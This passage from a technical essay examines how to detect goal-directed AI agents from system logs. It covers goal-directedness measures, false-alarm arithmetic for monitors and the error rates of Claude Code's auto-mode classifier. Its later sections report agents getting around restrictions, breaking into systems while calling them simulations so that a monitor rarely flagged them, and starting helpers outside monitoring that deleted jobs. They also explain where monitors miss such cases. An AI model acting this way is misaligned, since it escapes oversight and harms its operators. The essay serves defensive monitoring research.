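The comparison can also be badly wrong if it leaves out the true explanation. Suppose the log omits request identifiers, so the analyst can't test any hash and compares the goal only with a coin toss. The comparison would favour the goal by 1.8¹⁰⁰ to 1, which is more than 10²⁵ to 1, even if a hash had made every choice.

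### Why the thermostat is on the borderline

A thermostat can be described as a device with the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or as an agent with the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally simple, which is why Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge". They contrast it with the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well just by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but describing its goal takes one short sentence. A frozen neural network can therefore count as an agent in this comparison, although it would fail a test of whether it adapts when its actions have new effects.

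In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggests another reason to treat the thermostat differently. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and the goal of getting food explains what these behaviours have in common, which the animal's physiology is unlikely to reveal. A thermostat closes one switch in response to one reading, so it has no varied behaviours for a goal to unify. By this standard, a goal explains more about an operations agent that undoes a release one day and clears a queue the next than about an autoscaler that applies a single formula.

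Whether a component is classed as an agent or a device also depends on how the analyst counts computation. If computing time is ignored, a device can contain a complete planning program, so the agent description's advantage is at most the length of that program's description. If computing time counts against devices but not against agents' planning, almost anything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of a goal's description twice to compensate.

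### Scoring the fit to one goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions that assume a goal with random choice rather than with a set of rules. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better than chance someone can predict a component's choices by assuming that it optimises some *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes.

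The analyst first picks the choice to examine and a utility function U that it might serve. Real agents make mistakes, so the next step is to describe pursuit of U at every level of skill. For each level, the analyst uses the most random way of choosing that still achieves the corresponding average utility, which avoids adding other assumptions. For a single choice d in situation s, this gives

p(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

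where the sum runs over the available choices d′ and E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from choice d. When β is zero, every choice is equally likely, and as β grows, the best choice becomes almost certain. The analyst then finds the β that best predicts the recorded choices and compares it with guessing at random among the n options:

score = max over β of the average of [ log₂ p(d | s) − log₂(1/n) ].

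In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether cheese is on the left or the right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that picks a side at random scores zero.

This measure ranks the hash router and the thermostat in the opposite order from effective empowerment. The router determines the response time by sending each request to a quick server or a slow one, but it picks the quick server only half the time, so it scores zero for pursuing fast responses. A thermostat that always picks the action that moves the room toward 20 degrees scores 1 bit.

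However, a router with the fixed instruction "send everything to server 1" also scores 1 bit for as long as server 1 happens to be quicker. A thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room scores 1 bit too, because it reliably does the worst thing and β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure treats perfect failure like perfect success, and they suggest adding a minus sign when performance is worse than random. The fixed router is a harder problem because the score describes behaviour in the conditions where it was measured. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from accidental fits.

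### Outcomes beyond a component's reach

If a component's choices can't affect an outcome, its score for that outcome is zero. Every way of choosing then gives the same expected utility, so the formula makes all the options equally likely for any β, and no prediction can beat random guessing. The script that seemed to be protecting an unrelated billing database therefore scores zero for protecting it, provided the analyst knows that the script can't affect the database.

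### Searching for an unknown goal

An analyst may suspect that a component is pursuing a goal without knowing which one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unspecified way. In such cases, their method searches over utility functions as well as β and reports the best fit.

The search has to exclude goals such as "take exactly the actions that I took", because any fully predictable component would score perfectly on them. The analyst therefore defines utility over outcomes and leaves out the component's own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

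The search may also find a step toward the goal instead of the goal itself. Suppose an agent is trying to raise sales and can affect them only through response time. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent will then appear at least as goal-directed toward response time as toward sales. An analyst monitoring the agent can therefore find evidence of pursuit without waiting for the sales results, but that evidence won't show why the agent pursues fast responses.

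They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent walks to a goal past a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. As they made more of its moves random, from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the real goal fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for the best goal found by the search fell from 26.1 to 0.09. (These scores use natural logarithms and add up many moves.)

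In the second experiment, the agent always moved optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real goal mostly fell as the task got easier, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which looked like pursuit of a smaller, harder target. The method was therefore better at detecting that the agent had a goal than at identifying which goal. With one goal square, the search produced a lower score than the real goal did, so it probably missed the best fit. MacDermott and colleagues guarantee only a lower bound when the search uses a neural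 network, as it did here.

### The case that no measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such scores depend on a model that someone chose, and they give several examples of how much the choice can matter.

The first case is a mouse that wants cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. Similarly, the operations agent that had lost its permission to undo releases kept trying other methods without success. If nothing it could do would have lowered response time, it scores zero, just like the script and the billing database. This is a serious gap for a monitor, because a zero score excludes agents that are trying and failing to reach an outcome along with components that have nothing to do with it.

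In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse's choices "affect" this outcome depends on how the analyst models the situation, such as whether two routes to the black hole count as different outcomes.

Goals can also be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to cheese may want any cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese now but not later. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one more condition. An agent that keeps responses fast may aim to do so for everyone, only for paying customers, or only while someone is measuring.

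Goals are harder to infer from behaviour when agents respond to one another. A mouse that walks away from cheese while another mouse watches may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, so a model that treats everything outside one agent as a passive environment doesn't fit the situation. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An operations agent that waits because it expects the autoscaler to act could look idle to an analyst who modelled the agent in isolation.

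López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) raise a related objection in *A Matter of Time*. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state. Calling each of them an agent because it has a preferred state obscures the difference between standards that a system generates for itself and purposes that a user gave it. This difference matters for deciding what an agent is, but less for predicting an autoscaler, which will steer toward its 60 per cent target regardless of where the target came from.

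### Putting stated goals to the test

Rajcic and Søgaard argue convincingly that a score cannot reveal a component's one true goal, but their arguments don't show that the scores are useless. Dennett had already made the intentional stance relative to the person doing the predicting, and predictions made from it can still be right or wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard are "amenable" to using these measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

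An analyst can do this by writing down rival goals, with the predictions that follow from each, before looking at new data. Suppose two hypotheses about an operations agent are "keep responses fast for everyone" and "keep responses fast for paying customers". They make the same predictions about most incidents. Then ten incidents slow down only the free service. The first hypothesis gives each a 0.8 chance of a repair, and the second gives each a 0.1 chance. If the agent repairs one of the ten, the odds in favour of the second are

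(0.9 / 0.2)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 95,000 to 1.

The agent might have an even narrower goal, such as helping only large customers. An overseer loses little by ignoring that goal if it never changes the agent's behaviour. If it does, the analyst can test for it in the same way on later incidents.

Unreachable goals need a different remedy. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do under controlled conditions, then how fully it uses that ability on a task. An analyst can also judge each action by the information the agent had. If the agent couldn't have known that restarts wouldn't help, its restart may have been a sensible attempt to lower response time even though it changed nothing. Cases with several agents are the hardest to fix. An analyst can include the autoscaler's recorded actions in the situation the operations agent faced, but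 predictions based on this may fail once either component changes its behaviour in response to the other.

### Reading the agent's map

Arghal and colleagues tried to work out how an agent represents its situation from the internals of its language model. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, ten times on each of 300 grids and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change the agent's performance. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When a grid had two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the agent took the key in 67 per cent of runs.

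They then trained *probes*, small networks that predict information from a model's internal activity. The better probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares from activity before the model began to reason about a move. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were usually within two squares of the actual positions. The researchers used these reconstructed maps to test whether a bad move might have been good on the model's internal map.

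On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the errors came from an imprecise map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches must be due to chance, because at least one of the four moves is optimal on any map. The reconstructed maps also explained the agent's moves less well overall than the real grids did, at 82.5 per cent compared with about 87.

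Arghal and colleagues could also partly read the agent's plans. After the model had finished reasoning, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But it's unclear how the model uses the information the probes found. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

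Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a general sign of goal-directedness instead of a particular map or plan. They ask how much more likely a way of behaving is if someone picks a goal at random and solves for it than if someone picks the behaviour itself at random. For language models, they used a rough substitute for this measure. They trained some copies of Llama 2 on one random token in each text and others on every token, because they expected sparse rewards to encourage longer-range planning. A classifier could tell the two kinds of model apart from their internal activity, even on a second set of maths problems. This shows that the style of training leaves a trace, but it does not come close to showing that a model has a goal.

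Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave such traces at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given the raw weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. Many different sets of weights can do the same job. Their result is a good reason not to expect a universal signature of a goal, but it doesn't contradict Arghal and colleagues, who read the activity of a single model while it was running.

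### Does agency require a changing rule?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, start from how a system processes its inputs and don't try to name a goal. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but combines past and present inputs by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes with the system's own activity:

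Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ),

where I is the input, R the response, T the current rule and G the way the rule changes. They propose that agency requires Class III, though Class III alone isn't enough for agency.

The tests feed a system a known, varying input. If the same input produces different responses depending on what came before, the system has memory. If the strength of its response keeps shifting over the run, the rule governing its responses may be changing. In simulations, an electronic component with adjustable sensitivity showed such a shift, but one with memory alone did not.

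The hierarchy would not count a plain hash router as an agent, which seems right, but it is less helpful with thermostats. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off" thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Their simulated thermostat turns on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it doesn't control anything. A real thermostat controls temperature, and failing to reach Class III is not evidence against this.

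Whether a system belongs in Class II or Class III also depends on how the analyst describes it. G never changes, so if the analyst counts T as part of the system's memory, the system is a fixed rule with memory, which is Class II. The Adaptive Replacement Cache could go in either class, depending on whether the analyst counts its adjustable target as part of its rule or its state. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar criticism of Kenton and colleagues, whose algorithm finds an agent in a model only if someone has labelled certain variables as mechanisms.

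*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a more direct test for AI systems, which Chiappetta and Mahari based partly on how American courts treat intent. One part of the test scores how firmly a system holds a goal. A purely reactive system gets level 0, one that can restate a goal but is easily redirected gets level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context gets level 2. Evaluators have to interact with the system, because the test involves making its task ambiguous and trying to lure it away from that task.

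### What the methods need besides a log

A log can supply a component's inputs and choices, but most of these methods also need information about choices it didn't make or about its internal workings.

| Method | What it needs besides logged inputs and choices |
|---|---|
| Agent-or-device comparison | For the agent half, a model of what each possible action would have led to |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | The ability to try other ways of choosing in the same environment |
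| Probes of a language model | The model's internal activity, and examples with known answers for training the probes |
| Information-processing classes | Inputs that vary enough to reveal memory and change, usually from a deliberate test |
| Functional Intentionality Test (Chiappetta and Mahari) | Live attempts to confuse or redirect the system |

Orseau and colleagues had the full map of their grid, so they could calculate the best move toward each balloon. An analyst with only a production log can fit input-output rules, but can't tell which server would have been quickest for a request that went elsewhere. The comparison will therefore tend to favour describing the component as a device that follows such rules, because the analyst can't reliably work out what a goal-directed component would have done. MacDermott and colleagues likewise say that their score can't be computed from observational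 data alone. A realistic copy of the cluster could supply the missing outcomes, and so could a log of randomised choices that covered the alternatives that matter.

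## How many alarms would be false?

A monitor for deployed agents would apply tests like these to many stretches of log, nearly all of them harmless. Even if a test flags only one harmless stretch in a hundred, most of its alarms may be false.

Suppose an analyst divides a log into 100,000 windows, each covering one component for one hour. In ten of them, an agent is pursuing a result nobody asked for. A test that catches 95 per cent of those windows and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce these average counts.

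| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 999.9 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 98,990.1 |

The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless windows that the test flags, is 1 per cent. The *precision*, the share of flagged windows that contain the behaviour, is 9.5/1,009.4, or 0.94 per cent. An engineer would have to investigate about 106 flags for each real case. In general,

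precision = bd / ( bd + (1 − b)f ),

where b is the *base rate*, or the share of all windows that contain the behaviour, d is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the false-positive rate. A test that caught all ten would still have a precision of only 0.99 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, the analyst would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0095 per cent, or one harmless window in roughly 10,500.

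Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The test classifies 99 per cent of windows correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99 per cent correctly.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins. He imagined a small office network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software caught both and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be real. But if it caught both and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2 per cent would be. Several of the detectors Axelsson compared had published false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his target of one in 100,000. The arithmetic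 applies to any rare event, although he guessed the number of intrusions and the detectors are long out of date.

Misbehaviour by AI agents can be rarer still. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one response in 10,000 and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than two in a million. At two in a million, the test above would raise more than 5,000 false alarms for each true one. The real rates of misbehaviour may be higher, because these count only what the monitoring caught.

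### When the test is right and the alarm is false

A test for goal-directed control will also flag components that engineers built to control something, such as autoscalers and the .NET thread pool. These flags are correct, but they are false alarms for an analyst looking for agents that pursue unsanctioned results.

Suppose autoscalers and similar loops run in 5,000 of the 100,000 windows. A flawless test for control would flag all 5,000 along with the ten that matter, so its precision would be 0.2 per cent. Better statistics can't improve this. The engineers need a list of known controllers and the variable each is supposed to hold steady, so they can set aside expected control and examine the rest. The operations agent's entry would list response time but not the number of its own running copies.

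Known sources explained most of the alarms in one review of chat transcripts. Anthropic discovered that conversations with its contractors had run for eleven months without its filters for biological-weapons content. It had a Claude model search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts came from *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those 62, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report.

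Such a list can also hide a real case. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. It's therefore safer to exempt a component only for the variable it is supposed to control and keep testing it against all the others.

### Adding a second test

The analyst can run a second test on the flagged windows. If this test is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, it will keep 95 per cent of the 9.5 real cases and 1 per cent of the 999.9 false alarms. That leaves about 9 real cases and 10 false alarms, so precision rises to 47 per cent. A third such test would raise it to 99 per cent. Each test also misses some real cases, so after three the analyst would have caught about 86 per cent of them instead of 95.

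Two tests are independent if the second is no more likely to flag a harmless window that the first flagged than any other harmless window. Tests that use the same log are often not independent. Suppose one harmless window in 100 contains a surge in traffic that the log doesn't record. Each test wrongly flags 60 per cent of these windows and only 0.4 per cent of other harmless ones, so its overall false-positive rate is still about 1 per cent. But both tests will flag 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the roughly 1,000 surge windows, which leaves the analyst with about 360 false alarms instead of 10 and a precision of only 2.4 per cent. A third test with the same weakness would raise precision to about 4 per cent.

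Unlogged traffic can inflate both effective empowerment and transfer entropy. It would be better to follow either one with a test that fails for different reasons, such as an experiment that sets the number of servers at random.

Different tests can also miss the same incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In the most serious, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. One of the company's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, but about 50 per cent without it. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have missed the incident too, and its agreement with the first would have been falsely reassuring.

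### Ten thousand comparisons

An analyst who doesn't know which variable an agent might be controlling has to try many. Checking 200 components against 50 variables takes 10,000 comparisons. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 100 will look like control by chance. Related variables don't change this average, but they make the false alarms cluster. A component that happens to track load for a week may also appear to control queue length and waiting time, and the analyst could mistake one coincidence for three separate pieces of evidence.

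The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false finding, the chance of any false findings among 10,000 comparisons is about 1 per cent. But a component that offsets only a fifth of each disturbance may never produce strong enough evidence to meet that threshold. A threshold of one in 10,000 would allow one false finding on average. If ten of the comparisons involve real control and seven of those meet this threshold, precision is about 88 per cent.

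The analyst can also search one month's log at the 1 per cent level and then retest only the findings on the next month's log. The first search gives 9.5 real findings and about 100 false ones, and the retest leaves about 9 real and 1 false, a precision of 90 per cent. This works only if the analyst settles the details of the test before looking at the second month. The retest also removes only errors due to chance. If the log omits a daily cycle in traffic, for example, the same false findings will turn up in both months.

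Analysts can measure the false-positive rate, rather than assume it, by running the test on components known to be harmless. A plain hash router isn't controlling response time, for example, so flagging it as if it were is a false positive. The comparison should also include innocent feedback loops, because they are more likely to fool the test. If a test flags none of n independent harmless windows, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent therefore takes about 30,000 unflagged windows, and if they all came from one router, they would provide little evidence about any other component.

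### Two kangaroos boxing

Someone has to read the windows that remain after the tests, and people can be very bad at seeing what somebody is controlling. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed the rubber-band task that Runkel describes, using pens that recorded both people's movements on a whiteboard. The person on the left was told to keep the knot over the dot. Viewers watched the 32-second video and tried to guess the instruction.

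In the first study, 102 visitors to university open days watched it, and none guessed correctly. A common answer was that the person on the left had to draw something, such as two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the task was to copy the person on the right or to do the opposite. Yet most viewers found the correct answer convincing once the researchers suggested it.

The second study was online, and its introduction mentioned the knot. Of the 203 participants who hadn't seen the demonstration before, 26 (13 per cent) gave the right answer. In the third study, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the left-hand pen. Five in the first group and four in the second answered correctly.

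The groups in that last comparison were so small that watching the knot could have raised the success rate by as much as 16 percentage points without the study detecting it. The people told to watch the knot also rated how much time they spent watching it at only 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The result suggests that pointing people toward the right object isn't enough, but it doesn't show that studying the object carefully would fail.

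Willett and colleagues checked their answer with a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot near the dot, as seen by the person on the left. The model accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in that person's pen movements and drew almost the same picture. It had no information about pictures, and its only information about the other pen came through the knot.

"Do the opposite" describes the movements well but fails as a prediction. If a third person pushed the knot aside with a finger, only someone controlling the knot would correct it. Viewers of a video can't run this test.

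Reviewers can therefore see a goal that doesn't exist while overlooking the one that does. Nobody seems to have repeated these studies with engineers reading logs, and engineers might do better because they know the system. Still, it makes sense to treat a reviewer as one more test with its own error rates. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80 per cent of real cases but also sees a goal in 5 per cent of harmless windows. Given the 1,009 flags from the first example, this reviewer would confirm about 8 real cases and 50 false ones. If engineers then used the confirmed cases to tune the monitor, they would build the reviewer's mistakes into it.

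### Published error rates

AI companies have begun to publish error rates for monitors of working agents, though these monitors look for dangerous actions, not for control of a variable. The best documented is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where a classifier reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about the actions the first one flags. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

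Two other sources report tests of the classifier on different cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with 128 scenarios that varied in risk and in how many objects an action could affect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests.

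| Reviewer | Cases | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, first stage | Anthropic's own records | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Classifier, both stages | Anthropic's own records | 0.4% | 17% |
| Classifier, both stages | Outside stress test | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Classifier | Planted commands | Not measured | 11% |
| Human testers | Planted commands | Not measured | 86.4% |

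The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but causes more misses. Because Anthropic had only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. If one action in 10,000 went too far, about 98 per cent of the full classifier's alarms would be false.

In the stress test, the classifier blocked 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and 22 of 111 that didn't. It was about equally likely to block either kind, so a block was almost no evidence that an action exceeded the agent's authority. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, but when the testers counted only actions that reach it, the miss rate was still 70 per cent. A monitor's error rates can evidently vary a lot with the cases tested, so published rates may not hold on an engineer's own cluster.

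The human testers did so badly that combining them with the classifier would hardly have helped, since they stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. But they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have had less reason to be careful. These results also come from Anthropic's evaluation of its own product.

The number of alarms is weak evidence of how useful a monitor is. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, false alarms alone would produce that figure if the classifier checked about 26 actions per session.

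A light workload can also be misleading. Anthropic monitors its internal use of AI after the fact as well, and ai.rud.is reports that human reviewers receive about 50 records of agents' runs each week. At that pace, reviewing the 1,009 flags in the first example would take about 20 weeks. The workload is low partly because the monitoring samples only a small share of some kinds of traffic. The sampling rate was 0.2 per cent for one kind, which the blog says included all the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating. If a monitor picks single calls at random at that rate, it has only an 18 per cent chance of picking any call from an incident that lasts 100 calls.

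Anthropic later searched much more widely for incidents like the four break-ins. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. People reading 50 transcripts a week would have needed about 3,500 years to get through all 9.2 million, so the result depends on how often Claude misses such cases.

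### What each mistake costs

The abstract of *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that low precision creates: acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. On average, it's worth investigating a flag if

precision > F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of investigating a false alarm and M is the cost of ignoring a real case. If an investigation takes an hour and an ignored case leads to 500 hours of repairs, the threshold is 1/501, or 0.2 per cent. By this standard, even the first example's precision of 0.94 per cent would justify investigating every flag, as long as someone had about 1,000 hours to spare.

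The formula assumes that people stay equally alert through hundreds of false alarms, but false alarms make people more likely to miss real cases. Axelsson cites research on factories and power stations which suggests that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. In the study with planted commands, testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous ones early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with automated checks on its training tasks. Flagged tasks accumulated faster than people could deal with them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives.

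One way to limit the disruption from false alarms is to make the first response mild. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a session with 200 checked actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent gives a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block. That would be intolerable if each block ended the session, but in auto mode the agent usually just has to retry once.

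The harm from misses is harder to estimate because damage may be the first sign that one has occurred. ai.rud.is describes how an agent at Anthropic started helpers that ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Longer-lasting behaviour is also easier to catch. The runs in the four break-ins each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If an agent pursues something for 20 one-hour windows, a test that catches only 20 per cent of such windows has a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one, provided its misses are independent. An analyst looking for sustained control can therefore use a strict threshold that raises few false alarms. A monitor has only one chance to catch a single irreversible action, such as deleting a database,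 so it needs a looser threshold and a response that causes little disruption when the alarm is false, such as asking for confirmation.

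## What must a log record, and in what order should the tests be run?

In the invented log, the operations agent rolled back a release after response time reached 380 milliseconds, above the limit of 200. The entry doesn't include what else the agent had read, which other repairs it could have tried or how likely it was to choose the rollback, and each missing fact rules out at least one test.

Engineers who want to fill these gaps can start with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the work of AI agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model. A *span* is the record of one operation, such as a tool call, with its start and end times. Both documents have the status "Development", so field names may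 still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

The last column below draws on a list by Greptime (2026), a database company, of what versions 1.37 to 1.41 added.

| What to record | Why an analyst needs it | Generative-AI conventions |
|---|---|---|
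| The state the component saw | To find out what its choice responded to | Chat history and retrieval |
| The options it had | To compare its choice with the alternatives | List of tools, if engineers switch it on |
| Its choice | For every test | Tool name and call details |
| The probability of that choice | To estimate what other choices would have done | None listed |
| Later states, at a fine time step | To measure effects and corrections | Timing of the agent's own operations |
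| Outside disturbances | To tell control from a quiet day | None listed |
| Configuration changes and who made them | To tell adaptation from an engineer's edit | None listed |

Most companies already keep traffic figures and configuration histories, so closing the last two gaps mainly means joining those records. Authorship is harder to establish, because if an agent edits a file through an engineer's account, the edit is recorded under the engineer's name. Each agent therefore needs its own account.

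The list of tools is only a rough guide to an agent's options. A single tool that runs shell commands can restart a server or delete a database, so engineers should also log the agent's permissions at the time of each action. They can later estimate the probability of a choice by repeatedly restoring the agent's saved state and letting it choose again. If it chooses to restart the server in 14 of 20 runs, the estimate is 70 per cent.

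A cluster may also mix old and new formats. OpenTelemetry replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37, but it asks existing tools not to change the version they write by default. An analyst who searches only for the new name will miss entries from older tools and may conclude that the agents using those tools did nothing.

### Clocks, samples and lost entries

Suppose the cache evicts a piece of shared text at 14:15:04.100, and 50 milliseconds later a server gives a slow response because the text is gone. If the server's clock is 80 milliseconds behind, the log will date the slow response to 14:15:04.070, before the eviction. An analyst who relied on the order of the timestamps might then think the cache was reacting to slow responses. Tracing systems usually record which operation started which, which gives an order that doesn't depend on clocks, but this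 doesn't help with two components that never call each other.

Unknown delays cause similar trouble. Goyal, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Elasticity Detection*, tested whether other traffic on a network link was reacting to theirs. They first correlated the two series, but this worked only when much of the other traffic reacted, and with about the same delay as their own. So they sent their data in regular pulses, typically five a second, and looked for the same frequency in the other traffic, since a delay doesn't change the frequency. For the same reason, a constant clock error should do little harm to this kind of test.

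The log must contain readings frequent enough to show the rhythm of corrections. An earlier version of *Elasticity Detection* (Goyal, Narayan and colleagues, 2018) explains that if a pulse is shorter than the measurement interval, its high and low halves average out. To see the corrections of an autoscaler that acts every 15 seconds, an analyst needs readings every few seconds.

To save space, engineers often keep only a sample of log entries. If each entry independently has a one-in-ten chance of being kept, the log will contain a state, the action that followed and the result together only once in 1,000 times. Keeping one whole hour in every ten takes about as much space and leaves the sequences within that hour intact.

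Some systems log every slow request but only one in 100 quick ones. Suppose an agent restarts servers 1,000 times, and 100 of those restarts lead to a slow response. The log will keep all 100 of those and about nine of the other 900, so 92 per cent of restarts will seem to lead to a slow response. If each entry includes the probability that it was kept, the analyst can count each quick case 100 times and recover the true figure of 10 per cent.

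Logging systems can also lose entries when overloaded, which is when the components are busiest. Numbering each component's entries makes the losses visible. If entry 4,101 is followed by entry 4,119, 17 are missing, and the analyst can't treat that gap as evidence that the component did nothing.

### From the cheapest test to the most intrusive

It makes sense to read the configuration and the list of known controllers first, then run the tests that need only a stored log, and then experiment on a live cluster. Ranking components by effect in the log takes minutes, while a live experiment may slow down users' requests.

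The analyst uses the effect ranking only to decide which components to examine first. A small effect doesn't rule out goal-directed control, so the analyst should also examine every language-model agent and every known feedback loop, whatever its rank. An inquiry can end at this step only if the component has no way to change anything, including by sending messages to people.

Next, the analyst searches the log for disturbances and checks whether the component's actions offset them. If the component offsets disturbances only to the variable that engineers assigned to it, it is doing its job. The analyst can also rule out control of a variable if a disturbance to it had its full expected effect while the component had the time and capacity to respond. If a variable stayed flat, the analyst can't tell from that alone whether the component controls it.

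The third step examines what the component did after its actions began to have different effects, such as after a migration or the withdrawal of a permission. If it kept repeating an action that no longer worked, it is probably following a fixed rule, and engineers can correct the rule and close the case. If it found another way to get the same result, the inquiry continues. Engineers may want to restrict the component now, without waiting for the remaining tests. They should log the restriction, because it also changes what the component's actions can do and so provides another test.

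The analyst then writes down the simplest rule and the simplest objective that fit the record, and looks for entries where they predict different choices. The inquiry can end if the rule predicts the choice correctly in nearly all of those entries. Often there are no such entries, and then collecting more of the same log won't help.

Only an experiment can then narrow down the explanations. Engineers can start by replaying recorded situations, move on to tests on a copy of the cluster, and disturb the live system last. They can stop once they would take the same action under every remaining explanation.

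This order minimises the work required, but the first four steps all use the same log, so their errors aren't independent. The experiments provide a more independent check.

### Running a situation again

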